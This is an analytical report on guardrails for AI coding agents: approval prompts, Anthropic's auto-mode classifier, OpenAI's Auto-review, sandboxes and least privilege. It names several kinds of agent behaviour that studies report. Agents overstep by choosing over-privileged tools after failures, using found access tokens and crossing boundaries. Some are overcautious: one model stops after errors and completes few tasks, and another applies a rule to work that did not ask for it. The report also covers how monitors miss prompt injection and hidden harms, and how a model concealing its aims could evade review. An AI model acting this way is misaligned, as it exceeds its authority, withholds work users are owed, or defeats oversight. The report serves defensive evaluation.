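Approval rates can't separate careful users from careless ones, so a better test is to show people a command they should refuse. Anthropic did this before making auto mode the default. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

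The testers blocked the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed, so both blocked 137 and both allowed 110. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked only slightly, from 89.0% with the classifier alone to 89.6%.

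The testers also got worse as sessions went on, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue accounts for only a small part of the failure, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even near the start. Shorter sessions or fewer prompts might bring the block rate back to 17%, which would still be very poor protection.

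The artificial setting may have contributed to this. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a deleted file or leaked password wouldn't have harmed them, and people may read more closely when their own work is at risk. But the testers also knew someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized the position of the dangerous prompt, so the testers who had seen 50 prompts may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as working faster.

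Anthropic reports how many dangerous commands each side caught, but not how many harmless ones each would have refused, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The company also published the results to support a change to its own product. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is probably too large for these weaknesses to explain all of it.

Anthropic's data from real use support the same conclusion, though less strongly. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade how serious any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for it. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. However, users chose their own modes and may have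 chosen them for different kinds of work. Neither figure is the risk of an ordinary session, because all of these sessions had been flagged.

The experiment is good evidence for replacing approval prompts with a classifier, but not for choosing a classifier over a sandbox, because Anthropic didn't test a sandbox. A sandbox would have stopped some of the commands, such as an upload to a blocked address, even if they had been approved, but it would have let the agent delete files inside the project. Anthropic doesn't list the commands it used, so readers can't work out how many a sandbox would have stopped.

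### Who uses a sandbox

Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, surveyed developers before building a new sandbox for coding agents on the Mac. Of 80 respondents, 68 used coding agents. Of those, 26 (38%) were running their agent in an isolation environment, 7 had stopped doing so, and 35 had never done so. The 26 using isolation most often named Docker Sandboxes (12) and full virtual machines (9), and two had set aside a separate computer for the agent.

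Prasakis recruited a convenience sample through professional contacts, a startup community in Zurich, and Georgia Tech's course forum and Slack channels. A third of the agent users worked in cybersecurity. Prasakis therefore thinks real adoption is probably well below 38%, and treats the results as informal signals. Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way.

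The survey may also have undercounted the people who had some containment. Seven of the 35 people who had "never used" an isolation environment said their agent's built-in sandboxing was enough, which suggests they thought the question meant a separate tool. If their built-in sandboxes were on, the number of people with some containment would rise from 26 to 33 of 68, or nearly half. But 59 of the 68 used Claude Code, whose sandbox is off unless the user enables it, so some of the seven may have had less protection than they thought.

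The 35 could give more than one reason for never using a sandbox:

| Reason | Number of 35 |
|---|---|
| Had never considered it | 21 |
| Didn't know of any good options | 11 |
| Security benefit didn't seem worth the effort | 9 |
| Built-in sandboxing was sufficient | 7 |
| Had looked into it, but it seemed too difficult | 4 |

Most of these people hadn't got far enough to find sandboxes hard to use, and only four had investigated them and given up. A sandbox that is on by default would reach those who had never thought about one. But of the seven who had used a sandbox and stopped, six said the security benefit wasn't worth the effort. Seven people is a tiny group, but their answers fit what Trębacz and colleagues saw in Codex, where users who already had a sandbox found ways around it.

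Well-informed developers also disagree. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) studied what several prominent developers have published about how they work. One, Steinberger, gives a coding agent access to an entire projects folder without describing any further limits, and also runs a general assistant with full access to all of Steinberger's computers. Another calls a sandbox the only credible defense against prompt injection and considers Docker reasonable for most people, despite known ways to escape from containers. That developer doesn't trust the sandboxes built into coding agents because the documentation for them isn't convincing. So at least some people avoid built-in sandboxes because they want stronger containment.

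### How far sandboxes reduce prompts

Sandboxes can make agents less tiresome to use as well as safer. The harness has to prompt the user only for commands that would cross the sandbox boundary, so most commands can run without approval.

Anthropic's engineers report that the sandbox reduced permission prompts in Claude Code by 84%. *Claude Code sandboxing*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's material, attributes this figure to internal testing. Outside developers might see a smaller reduction because Anthropic's employees may have easier access to help with configuration.

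Cursor built its sandbox for the same purpose, and its February 2026 post describes how it set out "to reduce interruptions while improving security". The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Cursor enhances agent security with sandboxing on macOS, Linux, Windows* (2026), a brief summary of the post, reports that sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. *An AI coding agent that can't run shell commands*, an article on a developer site, also credits this figure to Cursor. Neither article explains how Cursor counted stops, so the 40% is weaker evidence than Anthropic's 84%.

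The two percentages are also measured against different baselines. Before its sandbox, Claude Code asked for approval before running most commands, apart from a few safe ones such as `echo` and `cat`. Cursor's users already had lists of commands that ran without approval, so a sandbox may have had fewer prompts left to remove.

In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 agent actions, mentioned earlier, about 93% of actions stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. Each of the other 720 would have interrupted a user in manual approval mode. The reviewing agent approved 713 of them and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. The reviewer therefore cut interruptions from 720 to 3, a reduction close to OpenAI's general figure of about 200 times fewer stops than in manual approval mode.

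A sandbox and a classifier can handle different parts of the same problem. Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode* describes a setup in which calls on the user's allowlist run immediately, other calls run in the sandbox if they can, and a classifier judges the rest. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that only about 7% of chats in this mode are interrupted at all, and that the mode is now the default for new Cursor users.

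They compare this with some business customers that previously saw roughly 40% of actions blocked. The first figure is measured in chats and the second in actions, and the comparison can't separate the sandbox's effect from that of the allowlist and the classifier, which also remove interruptions. But Cursor and OpenAI have both found that they can keep a sandbox without asking the user about every exception.

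### Setup and exceptions

People avoid sandboxes or turn them off even though sandboxes appear to reduce interruptions so much. The available evidence suggests that working inside a sandbox is usually easy, and that most of the trouble comes from setting it up and from giving the agent access to things outside it.

Prasakis asked the 33 current and former sandbox users which difficulties they had encountered, and they could choose several. Nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulties. The table groups the answers by where each difficulty arises.

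| Difficulty | Number of 33 | Where the cost arises |
|---|---|---|
| Had to set up everything from scratch | 8 | Setup |
| Initial installation too hard | 5 | Setup |
| Ports, local addresses or networking hard to get working | 8 | Crossing the boundary |
| Sharing files with the computer hard or slow | 7 | Crossing the boundary |
| Usual tools don't work inside | 2 | Crossing the boundary |
| Managing several sandboxes confusing | 5 | Running it |
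| Slow, or slows down the computer | 4 | Running it |
| Sandbox crashes or breaks | 3 | Running it |
| Sandbox needs a different operating system | 3 | Running it |

Setting up the sandbox and crossing its boundary account for 30 of the 45 answers. The other 15 are drawbacks of having a sandbox at all, which remain even when the user has configured it well. The categories overlap somewhat. For example, someone who can't share a file with the agent could call this a configuration problem or a result of isolating the agent from the computer.

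These respondents mostly used separate containers and virtual machines, where the agent starts in an empty environment, so users have to reinstall their tools, log in again and copy over their settings. A sandbox built into the agent, such as Claude Code's or Codex's, avoids much of this because commands run on the user's own system with restrictions added. On Linux, users still need two packages, bubblewrap and socat, before Claude Code's sandbox will work.

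Once a built-in sandbox is set up, the ongoing work is handling exceptions. Anthropic wrote in March that anything that needs the network or the wider computer breaks the isolation. A developer who mainly edits code and runs local tests might rarely notice this, but one who deploys software to a cloud service all day would constantly run into the sandbox's limits.

One such user, sergey-ltk, started the Cursor forum thread *Deep dive on sandbox*. They said that the sandbox confused the model by making commands fail and always ended in a request for approval. They needed the terminal to run Amazon's cloud tools and integration tests, which check that a program works with outside services, and called the sandbox "just a useless obstacle" for this work. The agent already had separate tools for editing files, so they thought the sandbox limited the terminal in exactly the cases where the terminal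 was useful.

A Cursor employee answered that agents don't keep to this division. They regularly use shell commands to read and write files, install software and chain several operations together, and any of these could affect the rest of the machine. This explains why the sandbox is useful, but it doesn't solve the problem sergey-ltk described. Because of the exceptions, sergey-ltk had gone back to an allowlist without a sandbox, which left ordinary commands uncontained too.

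*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* makes the related point that automatically approving sandboxed commands limits what the agent can affect only if the sandbox is configured correctly. A boundary that is too tight requires exceptions, which drive people to turn it off, while one that is too loose allows the actions it was meant to stop.

Prasakis's comparison of five Mac sandboxes suggests that better design can remove much of the inconvenience of sandboxing. All five isolate the agent in broadly the same way, using microVMs (small virtual machines with a stripped-down kernel), so the differences in convenience come from the rest of the product. Prasakis tested each for 23 features related to the difficulties in the survey. Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel passed 19, while Microsandbox, SmolVM and Shuru each passed 12. For example, Microsandbox, SmolVM and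 Shuru make users list the network ports they will need before the sandbox starts, whereas Docker Sandboxes lets users add a port while it is running and SideKernel opens ports automatically.

Prasakis developed SideKernel and also wrote the tests, which recorded whether a feature existed, not how easy it was to use. The scores are therefore better evidence that a convenience is possible than that one product is more pleasant to use than another. None of the five products notified programs inside the sandbox when a file changed outside it, and some development tools rely on those notifications to rebuild a project automatically. SideKernel also runs Linux inside its virtual machine, so developers can't use it to test native Mac applications.

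Making a sandbox more convenient can also weaken it. SideKernel lets the agent access the current folder without asking because Claude Code users expect this, and Prasakis accepts that the agent could damage anything there. SideKernel also opens ports automatically, so a malicious agent could expose a harmful service to the user's computer. It still asks for approval before the agent can access files elsewhere on the machine.

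## How well guardrails work in tests

Models now make many of the decisions that users once made at approval prompts. In their developers' tests, Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's Auto-review stop most dangerous actions and rarely block harmless ones. Outside researchers tested auto mode on harder cases and found that it allowed most of the harmful actions. Most of the difference in results comes from the choice of cases, so no single error rate describes either product.

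### How auto mode decides

According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, any user rule that forbids an action or requires a prompt takes effect before the classifier runs. An allow-list then lets through tools that can't change anything, such as those that read files or search code. The user's own allow-rules also apply at this point, except those that would permit arbitrary code, such as a rule allowing every Python command. Anthropic explains that otherwise the commands most capable of causing damage would never reach the classifier. It accepts that its list of such rules is incomplete.

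Edits to files inside the project also go ahead without review. Checking each one would slow routine coding, and the user can inspect the changes later through version control. Anthropic excludes certain protected paths from this exemption.

The classifier handles the rest, including shell commands, web requests, outside tools and edits elsewhere on the machine. It works in two stages. First, a fast filter, instructed to block when in doubt, answers yes or no in a single token (the smallest unit of text a model produces). Most actions pass and run immediately. If the filter flags an action, the classifier reads the same input again, reasons step by step and makes the final decision. The two prompts differ only in their last instruction, so the second stage can reuse most of the first stage's computation.

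The classifier is instructed to judge an action by its real effect, not just its wording. If the agent writes and runs a script, for example, the classifier should evaluate the script. It should also treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorized until the user agrees. A message such as "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not as permission. More than twenty default rules cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown sources and skipping safeguards on shared systems. By August 2026, Anthropic had also added sending code or secrets to outside destinations to the actions the classifier should never approve, even at the user's request.

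After an allowed action runs, the input probe described earlier checks the result. To succeed, an outsider has to get past the probe, redirect the agent, and have it propose an action the classifier accepts.

After a block, the session normally continues, and the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way forward. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code returns to manual approval, or ends the run if no user is present. Claude Code also denies an action if Anthropic's server should have reviewed it but returned no verdict. This follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults.

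### Anthropic's results from March 2026

Anthropic tested auto mode on three sets of actions. The first was 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents, which it used to measure how often the classifier blocked harmless work. The second was 52 real overeager actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. The third was 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, many of them disguised.

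| Stage | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52) | Leaks missed (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also lets through some dangerous actions that the filter had caught. Anthropic accepted this because frequent false alarms would bring back the interruptions that auto mode was meant to remove.

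The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure for everyday accidents, but it has the weakest statistical support. It represents about nine misses in 52 cases, and a sample that small is consistent with a true rate of about 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, which may be harder for a classifier to recognize.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request) hasn't agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the history on the server. The classifier found something that resembled approval and didn't check whether it covered the action's full consequences. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the instructions, but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

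Anthropic called the 17% a large improvement for people who would otherwise use bypass mode, but arguably a step backward for anyone who reviews each action carefully. The March figures describe an older version of the classifier, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. By late 2026 the default was Sonnet 5.

### Auto-review at the sandbox boundary

OpenAI's Auto-review has a narrower role because it reviews only requests that would otherwise need the user's approval. In the snapshot described earlier, 720 of 10,000 actions reached the reviewer, which denied 7. The sandbox contained the other 9,280, whether or not they were wise. A default Claude Code session lacks this protection.

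Unlike Anthropic's classifier, OpenAI's reviewer receives a compact transcript that usually includes tool results and the agent's explanations, but not its hidden reasoning, and it can occasionally inspect files. This gives it a better chance of identifying what a command would affect, but can also expose it to planted text. When Anthropic tried adding this transcript material to its own classifier's input, the classifier performed worse on overeager actions.

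Codex stops a turn after three denials in a row, or after 10 denials among the last 50 reviews in that turn. A user can override a denial for one retry of that exact action, but the reviewer still checks the retry and can deny it again.

Trębacz and colleagues report recall, the share of dangerous cases that the reviewer correctly denied. Recall was 90.3% on synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% on synthetic prompt injections that tried to run remote code, steal secrets or upload data. The injection figure falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, though Trębacz and colleagues consider most of the additional misses too minor to need blocking. Recall was 96.1% on the hard version of the MonitoringBench test, where a sequence counts as caught if the reviewer would reject any action in it. This is easier than stopping the particular step that does the damage.

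OpenAI's Auto-review let through 9.7% of overeager actions, and Anthropic's auto mode let through 17%. OpenAI used synthetic cases and Anthropic used real ones, so the lower rate doesn't establish that Auto-review is better. OpenAI also didn't publish the number of cases behind its percentages.

Auto-review approved 99.1% of the real requests that users had approved. The other 0.9% is an imperfect measure of false alarms, because some users will have approved requests they should have refused.

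### A worked example

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous, and auto mode performs as it did in March. It would block about 40 of the 9,990 harmless actions (0.4%). It would stop 8.3 of the dangerous ones on average and miss 1.7 (17%). About five out of six blocks would be false alarms, despite the very low false-positive rate, because harmless actions are so much more common.

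The fast filter alone would miss 0.66 dangerous actions on average, but it would block 849 harmless ones. Adding the second stage avoids about 809 of these false alarms but lets through roughly one more dangerous action. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one dangerous action gets through both stages is 84% (1 − 0.83¹⁰).

Anthropic says that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, included a denial, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But a 0.4% false-positive rate alone would produce a denial in 10% of sessions if each had about 26 tool calls. The 10% figure doesn't measure how many of those denials prevented harm.

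Expected loss also depends on what each miss costs. If *N* is the number of dangerous actions, *m* the miss rate, *X* the damage from one miss and *c* a cap that containment puts on that damage, then:

expected loss = *N* × *m* × E[min(*X*, *c*)]

Here E means the average. Suppose nine of the ten dangerous actions cost $1,000 each to repair, and the tenth destroys data worth $1 million. Suppose also that a sandbox, narrow credentials and backups together would cap the damage from any action at $5,000.

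| Safeguards | Dangerous actions that run | Expected loss | Largest single loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | $1,009,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Classifier | 1.7 | $171,530 | $1,000,000 |
| Damage cap | 10 | $14,000 | $5,000 |
| Both | 1.7 | $2,380 | $5,000 |

The classifier reduces the expected loss by 83% but leaves the largest possible loss unchanged. The cap reduces both, because nearly all of the expected loss comes from one rare and expensive action. If all ten actions cost $1,000 each, the classifier would reduce the loss from $10,000 to $1,700, and a $5,000 cap would save nothing. A builder who expects mostly small, repairable mistakes can therefore reasonably put the classifier first.

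The benefit of containment also depends on the cap holding. If containment fails to cover the million-dollar action one time in ten, perhaps because the agent works through an account the user has connected, the expected loss with both safeguards rises from $2,380 to $19,295, and the largest single loss returns to $1 million.

### Anthropic's later tests

Anthropic published several more tests before making auto mode the default in August 2026. Willison, commenting on the experiment with 1,053 testers described earlier, agreed that the classifier was better than asking people to approve everything, but pointed out that it still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

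Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions over a two-week pilot. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its environment, such as whether a repository is public before code goes there and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

Apollo then retested the classifier with attacks Anthropic had never seen. The classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. The miss rate over all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%, but that total includes attacks Anthropic had used to improve the classifier, so the result on unseen attacks is better evidence that the improvement carries over to new cases. Anthropic says it "worked with" Apollo but doesn't say whether it paid for the work.

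Anthropic commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to run a separate comparison of how well models resist prompt injection. The testers tested each model on 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen, running each scenario ten times, for a total of 720 attempts per model. A successful attack would have leaked sensitive data, enabled fraud or caused similar harm.

| Agent and mode | Attacks that succeeded |
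|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0% for each model |
| Recent Claude models, bypass mode | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, Full Access | 19.03% |

The 0% is weak evidence of auto mode's effect, because the Claude models resisted almost every attack even in bypass mode. If three models each faced 720 attempts in bypass mode, 0.09% would be just two successes. Auto mode can't improve much on that, so most of the protection in this test came from the models' training. Auto-review had more attacks left to stop, and the success rate with it was less than a third of the rate without it.

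Repeating each scenario ten times also makes the sample look larger than it is, because attempts at the same scenario are similar. Zero successes across 72 scenarios is compatible with up to about 4% of such scenarios being vulnerable, whereas zero successes in 720 independent attempts would put the true success rate below about 0.4% with 95% confidence.

The comparison with Codex has limits too. Trajectory Labs connected both agents to a browser through its own software, so the test left out safeguards built into the companies' own browser extensions. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. The attacks were tuned against an older Claude model, Opus 4.7, so none of the tested agents faced an attacker who had adapted to its defenses. Willison quotes Anthropic's Cat Wu as saying a month earlier that "we've pretty much mitigated every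 attack", but the test supports only the narrower claim that these attacks failed.

In Anthropic's analysis of flagged sessions, described earlier, the rate of serious unrequested harm was 6.3% with manual approval and 2.4% in auto mode. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested, but the data came only from accounts that had agreed to such use. Both percentages also depend on how readily the safety system flags a session. If it flagged auto mode sessions 2.6 times as often as manual ones, the two modes would have the same rate of serious harm across all sessions. Anthropic didn't publish the flagging rates.

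### Ambiguous requests and hidden effects

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a much higher miss rate, with auto mode letting through 81% of the actions that exceeded the user's authority. The study used 128 requests for routine server and code maintenance that were deliberately vague about which items the agent could touch. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job" when other people's jobs had similar names.

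This differs from Anthropic's 17% mainly because the researchers set out to test the limits of the user's authorization. They placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, so more than half of the 253 actions they scored were unsafe. Anthropic's cases came from ordinary work in which the agent had overstepped.

The researchers also counted edits that auto mode doesn't review. Their simulated systems kept records in project files, and the agent sometimes changed those files directly when it couldn't find the proper command. These edits account for 51 of the 115 misses. Without them, the miss rate is still 70%, so the exemption explains only a small part of the difference from Anthropic's figure. The classifier doesn't receive tool results, which makes it hard to determine whose job a command would cancel. Ji and colleagues say the two figures don't contradict each other, because they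 describe different workloads.

A command can also be harmful when the request is clear. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) discusses `make clean && make`, which normally deletes temporary files and rebuilds a program. The command's effect depends on a file in the project, and in one of the paper's examples that file makes the command delete the source code too. A reviewer that sees only the command can't tell whether it will do this.

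The researchers built 102 tasks with this kind of hidden harm, each paired with a harmless task that used the same request and command. With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. When the researchers replaced auto mode's classifier with their own system, Caper, the rate fell to 6.9%. Caper runs each command in a container without network access, records what changes, and sends a summary to a model for review. If the model flags a problem, Caper restores the container to its earlier state.

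A stricter reviewer wouldn't have solved the problem. Without the summary of effects, Caper's reviewer blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins, and 17.6% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm. With the summary, it blocked 1.0% of the twins, and harm fell to 7.8%. (These figures come from the researchers' own harness, and the 6.9% from Caper running inside Claude Code.)

The gap was much smaller on SABER, an existing set of 682 tasks with more varied dangers, where 14.8% of tasks ended in harm with auto mode's classifier and 10.0% with Caper in its place. Wu and colleagues ran auto mode's classifier on an OpenAI model and used a Chinese model, GLM-5.3-Flash, as the agent, so their results are better evidence about auto mode's design than about the product Anthropic sells. Neither set of tasks includes an attacker who detects the container and delays the harm.

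Caper uses containment to improve a behavioral guardrail. The model can judge real effects only because the container first keeps them from becoming permanent.

### A written rule and an enforced gate

Many teams rely on a file of written rules that the agent reads when it starts, which is simpler than a classifier. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026), an independent researcher, set out to compare such a file with an enforced gate and published the hypotheses and analysis code before the main run.

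Dhuri tested Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode (an open-source agent, here running a DeepSeek model) on small projects that tempted them to cross a boundary, with the products' own approval prompts turned off. In three sets of tasks, the agents could use a forbidden route after a refusal, call a destructive function, or follow a planted instruction to send out an access token. The gate was a filter that used a fixed list of forbidden requests and no model, so it counts as containment.

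With the gate in place, agents tried to cross the boundary in 5 of 90 runs, and the gate blocked every request. Three of those runs had no rules file, and the other two had one. All five involved OpenCode, while Claude Code and Codex never tried.

Dhuri planned to run the agents with and without the gate, but because of a script error, the runs with the rules file and those with no file all took place behind it. The study therefore can't show how often agents would have crossed these boundaries with only the written rules to stop them, which was the main security question. The only runs without the gate used a neutral file with no relevant rules, and forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of those 45 runs. The difference between three attempts and two is too small to show whether the rules file had any effect.

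One result suggests that it did. In all five runs of the destructive-function tasks without the file, OpenCode used an access token it had found in the project. With a rule against using credentials it hadn't been given, the agent tried to use such a token in one of five runs, and the gate stopped it, so no token reached the service. Five runs per condition are too few to settle the question.

The file had a clearer effect on ordinary work. In a separate set of coding tasks, Codex's score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7% when the rules file was present, while the other agents' scores moved by less than 2.5 points. One rule required certain requests to carry a unique key so that accidental repeats would do no harm. Codex applied it to parts of the program where the task hadn't asked for it, which caused hidden tests to fail. Dhuri considers this a defensible reading of the file, but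 the same text still led agents to behave differently, whereas the gate worked the same way for all of them.

The gate worked because Dhuri could list the forbidden requests in advance. It does not protect a boundary that nobody has listed.

### Average risk and the worst case

Tests like these can help estimate average risk when the cases resemble the agent's real work. They give builders good reason to think that a classifier prevents many everyday accidents without interrupting users much. But estimating average risk also requires knowing how often dangerous actions occur and how much harm they do, which a miss rate doesn't measure. A team whose agents mostly edit code might see a miss rate below the 17%, while a team whose agents manage shared servers through vague requests might see one closer to the 81%.

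The worst case is harder to test because it may not be in the sample. Showing with 95% confidence that a classifier misses fewer than one in 1,000 dangerous actions would take about 3,000 independent cases with no misses. Anthropic's sample had 52 real overeager actions. Even that result would apply only to cases like those tested, and one miss outside that range could do more harm than all the other misses combined.

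Attackers make this problem worse because they can search for the cases that a classifier misses. Willison worries more about prompt injection than about accidents. A limit on repeated blocks makes the search harder within one session, but an attacker can practice elsewhere and use only the attack that works. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its aims could make a harmful request look harmless, or act inside the sandbox, where its actions are not reviewed.

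Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems. That advice depends on users being far more attentive than the testers in Anthropic's experiment.

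## Why minimal permissions are hard to define

Containment can limit the damage from a dangerous action that no test anticipated, but someone has to decide where the boundary goes. Dhuri's small test projects needed only a short list of forbidden requests. Least privilege requires a longer list that covers everything the agent will need, so that the system can refuse the rest. Nobody has that list when a general-purpose agent begins its work.

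### Fixed programs and changing tasks

Christodorescu and colleagues compare agents with Android apps. An app does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can choose the matching permissions from those Android defines and show them to the user at installation. Analysts can also read the app's code to check why it needs each permission. A general agent has no purpose beyond what the user types, and it in effect writes a new program for each request, so there is no fixed code to check.

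In their GitLab example, described earlier, suppose the user asks for a comment and then for a summary of the same issue. The system could clear the agent's context and work out a new policy, which is secure but discards what the agent has learned. If it keeps the context, text that a stranger planted on the page could influence the new policy.

The permissions an agent needs can also change during a task. An agent summarizing an issue may find that the issue depends on another and sensibly decide to read that one too. An agent that falls for a prompt injection also changes its plan because of text it has read. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish the two cases by where the text came from and how much the plan changed, but agents can't reliably tell where an instruction came from.

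### One token for every task

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding agent that connects to GitHub using a classic personal access token with the `repo` scope. Scopes are the units of permission in OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to an account. The `repo` scope is very broad. It gives the agent about 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and they work in every repository the user can access.

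The agent needs two read-only tools to summarize the open issues in one repository. If the user has 50 repositories and all the tools work in each, the token permits about 2,000 combinations of tool and repository. The task needs two of them, or 0.1%.

GitHub also offers fine-grained tokens. One that allowed only reading in that repository would have prevented the leak of private code described earlier. But the same token would be too narrow if the user's next task were to fix a failing build, which means writing code, or if the one after that involved another repository. The user can make a new token for each task, approve each extension, or avoid these interruptions by issuing one token broad enough for everything.

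The main obstacle is the lack of a reliable way to decide which permissions each task should get, not enforcement. GitHub can already issue tokens that expire after an hour and cover only named repositories and permissions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) argues for making the permission decision at every tool call. A valid credential shows which agent is calling, but not whether the user's request covers this particular action.

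### Over-permission before agents

Programs and people held too many permissions long before agents existed. A GitHub workflow, for example, is a script that runs automatically on events such as a code change, often to test the new code. *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan et al., 2022) analyzed 447,238 workflows in 213,854 repositories and found that 99.8% of the workflows had more privilege than they needed, with read-write access to the repository instead of read-only.

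This complicates the usual explanation for agents, which is that their tasks change. A workflow is a fixed script, so its author could read it and work out which permissions it needs. Changing tasks therefore can't explain the 99.8%. Broad defaults and the effort of narrowing them are more likely causes, and both also apply to agents.

A second figure often quoted is that cloud identities use only 1% of their permissions. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa attribute it to a March 2023 Microsoft security blog post by Joy Chik, which reported findings from Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*. The post also announced new features in Microsoft's identity product, so the company had an interest in the problem looking large. Unused permissions can also be necessary. For example, an administrator may go a year without restoring a backup but still need permission to do so.

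Excess permissions persist partly because the people who hold them rarely use them. An employee who could technically edit the payroll database usually has no reason to try. An agent is more likely to use its excess permissions, because it looks for any route to its goal when the usual one fails.

### Agents that choose the more powerful tool

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu et al., 2026) tested whether agents restrain themselves when they have more authority than a task needs. Each of its 544 simulated scenarios had one task and six tools, three ordinary and three with higher privileges. Any of the six could complete the task alone. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to change an employee's manager. The agent can use the normal personnel system, which checks and records the change, or it can bypass the checks by writing directly to the database.

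A choice counts as over-privileged if a sufficient tool with less privilege is still available. Formally, choosing tool *t*ₕ at step *i* is over-privileged if

∃ *t*ₗ ∈ *U*ᵢ such that *p*(*t*ₗ) < *p*(*t*ₕ)

where *U*ᵢ is the set of sufficient tools that the agent hasn't yet ruled out and *p* is a tool's privilege level. The ordinary tools also returned temporary errors, such as a lost connection, to see how agents would react.

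Six of the 11 models made an over-privileged choice in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, did so in 64.9%, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed below 10%. Over-privileged choices became more common after tools failed. GPT-5.2 chose a high-privilege tool first in only 5 scenarios, but it chose one in 13 scenarios after one ordinary tool had failed and in 35 after two had failed.

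Ordinary safety training didn't fix this. Yang and colleagues tested two small models with and without training to refuse harmful requests. For one, Qwen2.5-7B, the score for harmful behavior fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed at privilege worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's rate of over-privileged choices to 27.0%.

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler remedy in a later rerun, *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* They added a label to each tool's description giving its type of access and a privilege score from 1 to 10, then ran all 544 scenarios on eight models. For Qwen3.5-397B, the largest Qwen model tested, the labels reduced the rate of over-privileged choices from 38.4% to 19.1%.

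Most of that improvement came from the model delaying its use of high-privilege tools. It tried all three ordinary tools, got an error from each, and then used a high-privilege one, which the benchmark doesn't count against it at that point. The share of scenarios it completed without any high-privilege tool rose only from 18.8% to 21.5%. Adding a written instruction to prefer low privilege and retry failed tools raised that share to 51.1%. In the benchmark, an ordinary tool always works on the second try, but an agent can't know that, so these figures overstate how reckless it is to turn to a stronger tool after three failures.

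The most restrained model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, made an over-privileged choice in 1.5% of scenarios, but its caution meant it completed only 19.9% of the tasks. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, reported the errors and stopped.

The tools were simulated, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. Results also varied with the setup. Llama-3.1-8B scored 55.9% in the original study and 12.9% in the rerun. But in both studies, some models used spare authority when they ran into trouble, which is a reason to remove it beforehand. Parkinson and colleagues recommend labels to complement enforcement.

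### Predicting what a task needs

One way to remove permissions an agent doesn't need is to predict which ones each task requires and issue a credential with only those. Noyan, an independent researcher, tested this in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*. Noyan used 600 written tasks for a fictional company with six departments and labeled each task with the permissions it needs from a list of 15. A small language model was trained on 500 of the tasks and tested on the other 100. The system grants a permission only if the department's role allows it and the model predicts that the task needs it.

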